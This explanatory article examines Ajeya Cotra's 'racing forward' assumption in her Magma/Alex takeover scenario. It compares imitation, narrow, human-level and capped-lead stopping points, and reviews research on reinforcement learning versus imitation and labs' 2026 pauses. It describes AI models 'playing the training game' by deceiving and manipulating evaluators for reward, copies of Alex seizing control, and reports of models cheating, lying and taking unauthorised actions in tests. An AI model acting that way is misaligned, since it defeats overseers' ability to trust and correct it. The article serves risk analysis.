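# Training AI as far beyond human ability as possible, and the case for stopping sooner

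## What is assumed when a developer is said not to stop

The racing-forward assumption is a premise in arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that developers will train the most powerful models they can, and will not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they tried. The name comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a research scientist can do at a computer. The story ends with many copies of Alex seizing control from humans.

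Cotra argued that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold together, one of which is that companies race forward. People who reject this conclusion may doubt her account of training, or may only doubt that a company would keep advancing its AI that far. To tell these doubts apart, readers need some idea of how Magma, the company in her scenario, trains its model, Alex.

### How Magma trains Alex

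A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The model Alex takes an image of a computer screen as input and outputs a keystroke. Training adjusts these values little by little until the model produces the outputs the trainer wants.

Magma starts by pretraining Alex, which means feeding it large amounts of text, video and other data and adjusting it to predict what comes next. OpenAI made its language model GPT-3 largely this way, by having it predict the next word. A model could predict a narrow sort of text, such as one newspaper's wedding announcements, just by memorising them all. Cotra argues that memorising becomes hopeless once the text is varied enough, and that crude statistics are too inaccurate. High accuracy on everything at once pushes a model towards something like an understanding of cause and effect and of how people behave.

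Next, Magma shows Alex what a person at a computer saw and trains it to do what the person did. Both stages count as imitation training, since in both Alex learns to match something people wrote or did. By the end, Alex behaves roughly like a person at a keyboard instead of hitting keys at random.

Then comes reinforcement learning. Alex attempts a task and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how it did, and the training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Cotra divides the process into episodes, each a string of timesteps with an observation, an action and sometimes a reward r. At timestep t, in an episode that ends at timestep T, training pushes Alex to maximise

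r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)r_T

where γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The rewards come from many places. A game supplies a score. Reviewers judge whether code is clean, and a compiler catches its bugs. A human evaluator gives a high mark to an answer that he or she believes is true, whether or not it is. Cotra calls the whole recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. Imitation gives Alex a human example to match; here it has only a score, and any route to the score will do.

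The product is an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, such as sending emails, running programs and acting on the results, to reach some goal. It is also general, unlike a narrow system such as a chess program, which is highly competent in one limited domain and of little use outside it. Magma wants Alex to handle whatever comes up in a laboratory's working day. It also wants Alex to be aligned, meaning that Alex's aims match what its developers or users intend.

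### Three assumptions of unequal standing

Racing forward describes what Magma tries to do, and the assumption that Cotra called "HFDT scales far" is that it succeeds. With larger models and more and harder tasks, but the same basic method, training eventually produces models that can advance science on their own, and then more powerful ones still. Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, Magma puts real effort into making Alex behave well from day to day. Evaluators reward honesty and penalise harm, and researchers look for lapses, train against them and test again, until no test they can devise finds a fault. But Magma takes only the most obvious steps to prevent a takeover specifically.

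Cotra found the scaling assumption plausible enough to examine, but did not defend it in the essay. She wrote that she made the other two assumptions, that companies race and that their safety efforts are naive, not because she believed them but as a starting point for working out what would happen without special precautions. In her experience, people asked about the odds of a takeover soon drifted into discussing how governments or companies would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to set that question aside. It is therefore a mistake to cite the essay as a forecast that companies will race. She did think, however, that if companies race, their safety efforts may turn out naive in practice, whatever they intended. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who took up the question of countermeasures, described a similar default in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He argued that if present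 methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely unless people take specific measures against it.

The story is unrealistic in other ways, as Cotra acknowledged. Magma makes Alex from scratch in a single run and keeps it in the laboratory until it is finished, in a world that earlier AI has barely changed. Cotra expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of training on the job. She still saw a significant chance, which she specified only as more than 5%, that transformative AI (AI that brings an explosion in science and technology) would arrive within ten years. She claimed that a more realistic story would lead to the same main conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions.

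### What racing forward contains

The phrase combines a claim about intent, that Magma tries to make its models as powerful as possible, with a claim about level, that the models end up far more capable than humans. Cotra qualified the second claim with "at least collectively". The comparison is between what all the copies of Alex can do together and what humanity can do together, so no single copy has to outthink the best living scientist. In the story, Alex's release multiplies the supply of top research talent by orders of magnitude and packs decades of innovation into months.

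The models can also reach ambitious goals in ways that humans cannot anticipate, which is what Magma wants. Its engineers would consider the training a failure if Alex could not find clever ways to achieve difficult, open-ended goals, so they design the tasks to encourage long-range planning and unorthodox solutions.

Finally, Magma does not stop at some safer point on the way. Cotra explicitly excluded two such points: a model that imitates what a human would do in a variety of situations, and a narrow system.

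Other people would draw the line elsewhere. One option is to stop at a human-level system, a general system about as able as a skilled professional at most intellectual work. Another is a capped lead, which lets AI pass people only by a limited margin that developers raise as their safeguards improve. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has taken a position close to this. In a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until developers have established shared safety standards. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

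### Running the story with an earlier stop

Cotra's path from training to takeover has five steps. The following are rough inferences from the premises of her thought experiment about how each step would change if Magma stopped early. Some are firmer than others.

| Step | Imitator | Narrow system | Human-level system | Capped lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma trains Alex on diverse tasks and for good behaviour | Partly: diverse examples, no rewards | No: one domain | Yes | Yes |
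| Alex becomes a broadly competent, creative planner | Partly: it plans as people do | Not outside its domain | Yes | Yes |
| Alex understands its own training | Possibly, if the model is strong | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewards Alex for deceiving its overseers | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes, and people catch less of it |
| Copies of Alex seize control | Unlikely by this route | No | Depends on how many copies there are and what they work on | Depends on where the cap lies |

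The training itself changes only for the imitator and the narrow system. Magma gets an imitator by stopping before reinforcement learning begins, so Alex still sees material from every field but nothing scores its results. Magma gets a narrow system by keeping the scoring but no longer training Alex across many fields. If Magma wants a human-level system or one with a capped lead, it uses the original training method and stops sooner.

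A model that imitates people well will produce plans like theirs, because the record of what people wrote and did is full of plans, though nothing in its training pushes it towards a plan that no person would have thought of. Narrow systems look safer. Cotra observed that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had arguably memorised long sequences of moves and had little that would carry over elsewhere. But she also noted, crediting the researcher Eric Drexler, that many specialised models, none of them able to plan well outside its own field, might plan generally when connected. A rule that Magma will build only narrow systems therefore has to cover combinations of models as well as individual ones. The essay assumes little more planning ability than a human-level Alex would have. Cotra expected HFDT to produce competent planning over about as wide a range of domains as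 humans manage.

The same is true of what she called situational awareness, a cluster of skills that includes knowing what one is, who has power over one, and what shaped one's behaviour. She gave examples along a scale. A video game character has none of it. GPT-3 had a little, and could state that it was a language model but did not consistently predict text about how OpenAI had built it. Dogs know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. She compared Alex to a student of English who knows how the professor's politics affect grades, and to a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues affects promotion. She thought Alex would probably know its own situation better than either. But both are ordinary people, so this step of her argument still holds if developers stop at human level. An imitator might also develop situational awareness, since its data contain plenty about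 machine learning and human psychology. A narrow system such as a StarCraft program would not. The exception is a narrow system for writing training code, because its domain includes how it was made.

Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes gets a higher reward than an honest one. If a model can recognise these cases, training will push it towards deception, and penalising the lies that evaluators catch does nothing about the lies they miss. Cotra called the resulting behaviour "playing the training game": Alex, the model in her scenario, appears safe at all times and manipulates people when doing so increases its reward. This behaviour requires both a reward and some understanding of the people who give it. A model trained only to imitate may reproduce lies from its data, but it isn't rewarded for them. A narrow system has a reward but hardly any understanding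 of people, so it may exploit a bug in a scoring program without any notion of fooling a person.

A human-level system has both. In 2022 that was a prediction, but there is now some relevant evidence. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, reviewed the recent evidence in lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his view that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. This is one expert's reading, but he was describing models that already exist, and it suggests that the pressure towards deception arises before AI is far beyond human ability.

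In Cotra's takeover scenario, the developer, Magma, can shut down its model, Alex, or return it to an earlier version while it is in the laboratory, and Alex's best way to get a high reward is to please its evaluators. After release, copies of Alex change the world faster than people can follow, and people keep rewarding results they understand less and less. Cotra argued that at some point Alex would get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. A model with some other goal would have just as good a reason to seize power, since power would give it the security and resources to pursue that goal. A model that imitates people has no reward to seize, though it might copy someone's ambition. A narrow system cannot carry out a takeover, although people could misuse it badly.

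Stopping at human level is the hard case. One Alex with the abilities of a good engineer is no threat to humanity, but Magma would run many copies in parallel. With enough copies, systems that are each at human level may still be collectively superhuman, which is all that Cotra's wording requires. Magma also keeps training Alex on the work of the released copies, which includes machine learning research. For the purposes of her conclusion, Magma has not really stopped if it holds each system at human level but leaves the number of copies open and lets them design the next model. If it limits both, the last step probably fails.

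A capped lead blocks the takeover, almost by definition, only if the cap is below the point at which the models could defeat humanity. It is hard to tell which side of that point a cap is on. By this stage Alex passes every safety test, and would do so whether or not it was playing the training game. Magma would therefore learn very little from Alex's good behaviour, and would have to set the cap by what Alex can do.

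The assumption that a developer does not stop determines both how the AI is trained and how capable it becomes. The AI is rewarded for results across every kind of task, which gives it its motives, and it reaches a level of ability that lets it win. If the developer stops at imitation or narrow skill, the training method changes and the argument fails at an early step. Stopping at human level or at a cap changes only the level of ability, so four of the argument's five steps remain. The outcome then depends on whether the limit is low enough and whether it holds.

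### The hope that laboratories would pause

Cotra's impression was that many safety researchers hoped or planned for laboratories to push on until they reached a "dangerous zone", then pause and take more care. She was substantially less optimistic. If enormously powerful systems are possible, she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to build them, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thought people across the world might coordinate on more caution, but that this would take a lot of preparation and would be much more likely if they first agreed on the danger.

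Events in 2026 partly support both the hope and the doubt. OpenAI paused some of its work in August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that its rival Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. OpenAI also began to require its strictest security safeguards for work on its Astra models, because it had determined that they may have a critical level of ability in computer attack and defence. So companies did slow down after reaching a zone that they themselves considered dangerous. But the pauses were short and partial, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping."

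The companies' own documents show the pressure that Cotra described. Anthropic wrote in June that slowing down would be good, but that everyone could end up less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted by Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Neither text commits a company to racing, but both make the company's caution depend on how cautious its competitors are.

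### Cotra's later statements

Cotra has since joined METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025, shortly before the move, she argued that society may be approaching a period in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. She called for early warning systems, transparency requirements on companies, and a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems that AI creates. Redirecting AI labour relaxes the 2022 assumption, because it requires companies to turn a good part of the work away from building more powerful successors once their systems can do research, which Magma, by stipulation, never does.

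The prospect is closer now. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Cotra compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces her remark. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. In 2022 Cotra had thought transformative AI plausible in the next 15 to 30 years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes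 her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that systems emerging from such a feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilisation.

She prefaced that last claim with "if we go through this feedback loop". There was a condition in 2022 too, but it was that Magma's engineers pushed aggressively for the most powerful model they could get. A company whose models do much of its research could go past human level, and past any cap, just by carrying on as before, so it would have to decide to stop.

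People disagree about how close anyone is to that point. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and also quoted Cotra, who called for far more and better concrete evidence. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that he expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear.

In his November lectures, Christiano gave an estimate much like Cotra's: a roughly even chance of a takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to Christiano and Wiblin. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, since he and Cotra are married and belong to the same small circle of researchers. Christiano hopes people will do better than that, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses, so in his view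 not racing at full speed would avoid only part of the danger.

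## How imitation, narrow skill and training for results differ

Of the two stopping points that Cotra excluded, imitation concerns how a system is trained, and narrow skill concerns the range of things it can do. The alternative to imitation is training for results, in which the developer rewards whatever works. Either method can produce a narrow system, such as a chess program that learns by copying people or by winning games. The leading systems of 2026 are broad, and their developers also train them for results, so they are already past both stopping points.

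### Two objectives

A language model or a game-playing network assigns a probability to everything it might do next. Write x for one thing it might do, such as a sentence, a program or a move, and p(x) for the probability the model gives it. In imitation training, the developer collects things that people did and adjusts the model to

maximise the average of log p(x), where people produced each x

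The logarithm heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something a person then does, and a probability of zero would score minus infinity. A model scores best when it matches people's habits exactly, so if people do something a tenth of the time, the perfect imitator does too.

In training for results, the developer gives each x a reward r(x) and adjusts the model to

maximise the average of r(x), where the model produced each x

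The most important difference is whose actions the model learns from. An imitator learns from what people did, and its score doesn't depend on whether their actions worked. A model trained for results learns from its own attempts, which are scored the same even if no person would have made them.

Reward alone can be too much of a good thing. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the model that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the single x with the highest reward. This is true even if the reward captures exactly what people want. It does no harm in a Go program, which only needs the best move. A language model that always produces the same sentence is useless, and earlier work on translation, summaries and dialogue had found text becoming less fluent and more repetitive under this kind of training.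 Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the imitator:

maximise the average of r(x), minus β·D(π, p)

Here π is the model in training, p is the imitator it started as, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model under this objective is

π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

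where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each x starts with the probability it had in the imitator, and training multiplies this by a factor that grows with the reward. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a case of Bayesian inference, in which the imitator supplies the prior beliefs and the rewards supply the evidence. On this reading, a penalised model is still partly an imitator, and β fixes how much of one.

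### An example with two moves

Suppose experts in some game often reach the same position, where they play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. Move A wins 50% of games and move B wins 70%, so the experts usually choose the worse move.

A perfect imitator also chooses B 10% of the time, so it wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52% of games. A model trained for results without a penalty learns to always choose B and wins 70%.

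Training with the penalty gives a result in between. The imitator's odds of choosing B over A are 1 to 9, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.2/β), where 0.2 is the difference between the two win rates. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, which is not quite enough to make B the favourite. When β is 0.05, the multiplier is about 55, which is more than enough.

| Player | How often it plays B | Games it wins |
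|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 10% | 52% |
| Imitator that always picks the experts' commonest move | 0% | 50% |
| Trained for results, β = 0.1 | about 45% | 59% |
| Trained for results, β = 0.05 | about 86% | 67% |
| Trained for results, no penalty | 100% | 70% |

Another move, C, would win 95% of games, but no expert has ever played it. If the imitator gives C a probability of zero, penalised training leaves it at zero, since zero times anything is zero. Real models give nearly every move some tiny probability. If the imitator plays C once in a million games, the best penalised model at β = 0.05 plays it roughly once in 800, so almost all the benefit of C is lost.

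Without the penalty, the best model plays C every time. But a model can only learn to prefer C by playing it, and one that plays it once in a million games may never learn this. The formulas describe where training would end up with unlimited practice, and how close a real training run gets depends on what the model happens to try.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran much the same comparison on a real game. Its program AlphaGo learned Go from expert games and then by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

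AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the network to match the search's move choices and to predict the actual winner. Training starts from random play and repeats this cycle, and each improved network makes the next search stronger.

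Part of this training is imitation. The network learns to match the search's moves through the same term in the training formula that developers use to fit a network to human moves. But here the network is copying its own play, strengthened by search, and that play keeps improving because the network also learns from who wins each game.

The researchers also trained a second network of the same design on human games from an online Go server, then tested both networks on games between professionals. The human-trained network was better at imitation, picking the professional's actual move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger self-taught network after 40 days. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

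The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win a professional game, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network, though it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves. One sentence of the paper reverses the error comparison, but its table of results is clear.

After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version later won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. This suggests that starting from human games can be a handicap in the long run, although Master also used hand-designed features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

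The program's strength came from search as well as training. Without search, the larger network had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, then settled on variations that nobody had known. It learned about "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners study early, only late in its training, so it evidently mastered Go by a different route from people. But Go is unusually well suited to this sort of learning. The program had the exact rules and could easily play millions of games, and every game had a clear winner. A company training a system to run a laboratory has none of these advantages.

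### Why copying people has no strict ceiling

A plain imitator can almost never do better than the people it copies, but a slightly modified one can.

If nine experts in ten always play move A and the tenth always plays move B, the imitator still wins 52% of games, which is better than nine of its teachers but well short of the tenth. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If every expert contributes equally to the data, a perfect imitator learns the average of their probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's.

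People who use a model can get round this by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest outputs. At temperature 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the likeliest output, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. A weak chess player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then blunder and lose the queen. Other weak players make that mistake in other positions, so the vote goes against the blunder nearly every time.

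Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without the board, rules or player ratings. They limited one model to games by players rated up to 1000, another to 1300 and a third to 1500. At a temperature close to 0, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above every player in their data. Most of this gain came from much better play in a small number of positions.

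The model capped at 1500 did not improve on its teachers. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. The experiment shows that an imitator can outplay all the people it learned from, but 1500 is still an amateur's rating, so this is not evidence that an imitator can outplay the best players in the world.

In the example, a vote that always picks the experts' most common move would always play A and win 50% of the time, slightly less than ordinary imitation, because it never plays B, the better move that the experts occasionally chose. If the experts had played B 60% of the time, ordinary imitation would have won 62% and the vote 70%. Averaging removes scattered errors, but it keeps errors that most experts share and may make them worse.

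Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes a different argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing primes and multiplying them, but a model would have to factor the products to predict it. The model also has to predict scientific papers, which report experimental results that their authors could not have predicted. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. So training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached the ability of the people who wrote it.

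Commenters on the essay accepted that the objective has no cap at human level, but disputed its claim that the task is harder than being a human. People also face tasks in life that nobody does perfectly. And even if an objective would reward a superhuman ability, a particular network may not be able to acquire it. For example, a model can score well on the whole internet while failing to factor a single large number.

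Training a model to predict very well can also leave it with abilities that nobody sees in its ordinary behaviour. Yudkowsky compares a strong predictor to an actress who plays a character less clever than she is. Suppose an imitator has learned from thousands of recorded games that B wins more often than A. It would need this knowledge to predict how the games end, but on its own turn it still plays A 90% of the time, because the experts did. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related argument that people who describe AI as merely predicting the next word confuse the training task with the system it produces.

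### Superhuman in one field

Chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades without causing much alarm. By 2017, programmers had tuned the strongest engines so closely to chess that adapting them to another problem took a great deal of human work, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero. AlphaZero used one general method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the method still produced narrow systems, since each trained network played only one game.

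Protein structure prediction is another example. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of building blocks, which no biologist can do by looking at the sequence. AlphaFold learned mostly by matching examples, as an imitator does, but the examples were structures that laboratories had measured, so human skill at the task did not limit it. Whether a system that learns from examples can outperform people therefore depends a good deal on where the examples come from.

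Narrow systems such as AlphaFold and chess engines cannot spend money or manipulate people to get better results. A person decides which protein AlphaFold should analyze and what to do with the answer. A general system can take over those decisions. It can identify that a biology problem needs a statistical method, write the program, order the materials, and persuade a colleague to help. It can also move on to tasks that nobody specified when it was trained. Because people no longer have to connect one skill to the next, they have fewer chances to check the work.

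Training for results is also much harder for general systems, because tasks outside games rarely come with a score. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give this as the reason game-playing systems never moved on to everyday problems. Those systems had mastered closed tasks with one precise reward, while most real tasks are open-ended and have many vague rewards. Most of the field switched to training on human text, which offered breadth without needing a score. Silver and Sutton think AI systems lost the ability to discover things for themselves in the switch.

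### Rewards for work that a computer can check

Developers have since combined the two methods, as Magma does with Alex. They start with a broad imitator, called the base model, and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the checker returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so nobody has to read the reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early products of this approach, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

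Training for results clearly raises scores. People disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes the model use abilities it already had. The best-known case for the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared base models with versions trained this way, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct.

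The number of attempts allowed per problem can change whether a model scores higher before or after reinforcement learning. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one on 30% of attempts and the hard one on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one on 90% of attempts and the hard one never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the hard problem at least once, so its average is about 96%, while the trained model's average can't exceed 50%.

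Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

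With 128 attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23. Luck is much less of a concern in programming, because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The researchers also found that the trained models' arguments were ones the base models already tended to produce. They concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent but had not created any new kind of reasoning.

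In terms of the earlier example, training had moved the models from A to B and had never found C.

The result is strong for the models tested, but these were small by the standards of the leading companies and worked on self-contained problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps of interaction might do more. The question was still open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, often from easier to harder. There is good reason to expect it to help, because a model that never solves a problem never gets a reward for it and so learns nothing from it. Practice on easier problems may raise the model's chance of solving the hard one above zero, and ordinary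 training can then raise it further.

The distinction is also harder to draw on long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the job more than a third of the time. Running the base model 256 times would almost certainly not have completed the job, even though every step was within its ability and one could say that training added nothing new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that even random typing would produce a correct argument given enough attempts. They reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of tries, which is a fair answer for a mathematics problem but much less reassuring for a month of research.

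The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly brings out existing ones matters to anyone who wants to stop at imitation. If it mostly brings out existing ones, a model trained only to imitate already has most of the dangerous abilities as well as the useful ones, and anyone with the model, a way to check its answers and enough computing power can get at them by trying many times. Stopping at imitation is a more reliable limit if reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

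Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, extended what the weaker model could solve. Distillation is imitation training with an AI system as the teacher. A rule that permits imitation would therefore have to specify which sources a model may imitate. Otherwise, a company could follow the rule and still copy a system that somebody else had trained for results.

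### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in their essay that human data is running out as a source of progress. Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the material that could still improve a strong system, and that material can't include theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn mainly from their own experience, meaning data they generate by acting and seeing what happens, because this data gets better as the system does.

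Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. If Yue and colleagues' result held everywhere, this practice should have made AlphaProof more reliable and done little else. Silver and Sutton believe that it let AlphaProof explore mathematics beyond the existing proofs. Both groups may be right, since the small models that Yue and colleagues tested had far less practice than AlphaProof.

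Silver and Sutton object to human judgement as well as human examples. Companies often train a model by asking people which of its answers they prefer. The person usually decides before anyone has acted on the answer, so the model cannot learn that an idea works if the judge does not see its merit. In the example of the two moves, if the experts gave the reward instead of the game, they would mark A higher because they believe in it. The model would learn to play A every time and win 50%, so even with reinforcement learning it would do no better than the experts, and might do worse.

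They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A cook can judge a recipe by reading it or by tasting the cake, but only tasting gives a grounded reward. Exam marks could reward a system that teaches Spanish, and measurements of strength could reward one that designs materials. To keep such a system useful to people, they propose letting the user state a goal in ordinary words, such as getting fitter. A second network would turn the goal into a mixture of measurements, like heart rate and hours of sleep, and adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy with the outcome.

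Imitation has limits, but Silver and Sutton overstate them when they write that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The chess models of Zhang and colleagues went beyond the knowledge of every player they learned from. A system that only combined information scattered across millions of papers might also find things that no one knows. The claim is more convincing for errors that everybody shares. Silver and Sutton say that a model trained to reason from the writings of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that it would have to run experiments to find out otherwise.

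The essay is also a manifesto, and Silver now has a stake in it. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round. The post links the company to the ideas in the essay.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals in the world gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that no longer thinks in human terms may be harder to understand. A system rewarded for a measurement may also learn to cheat on it. Silver and Sutton hope that people can correct a bad reward gradually, as they notice its effects, before the harm becomes large. This assumes that people can see the effects and that the system lets them make the correction, and neither is true of Cotra's Alex after its release.

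They also expect the physical world to slow progress, because experience there takes time and a new drug will still need long trials. This limit applies in medicine and much of engineering, but hardly at all in mathematics and programming, where a checker can return a result in seconds. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments can take weeks of computing but much of the work is writing code.

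## The view that AI should be made as capable as possible

Silver and Sutton describe how AI might go beyond human knowledge. People who think developers should make AI as capable as possible rely on three claims, which often get mixed together. They say that more capable AI would do a great deal of good, that stopping is pointless because rivals would continue, and that people can learn to make powerful AI safe only by building it.

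A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who expects superintelligence to end in disaster could still think that his company must build it before a worse one does. Someone else might be convinced of the benefits and be happy to wait fifty years for them. Unlike the other claims, the one about rivals would lose its force if everyone agreed to stop, because it is only a reason to build superintelligence before someone else does, whether or not superintelligence is worth having.

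### What the companies said they wanted

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He added that it was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence, because superintelligent tools could speed up science far beyond what people manage on their own, and so make the world much richer. A month earlier, according to TIME, he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long continuation from there to superintelligence. If he is right, most of the benefits he hopes for will come only after AI passes human level.

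Meta followed in July 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, while rival companies, Fortune (2025) noted, talked more about scientific and economic breakthroughs. He also acknowledged risks, which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read as a sign that Meta might release fewer of its models for anyone to download.

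Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in 2024, announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by contrast, is a plan for safety research. It prepares for AI that exceeds human ability because its authors see nothing in present methods that would stop AI at human level.

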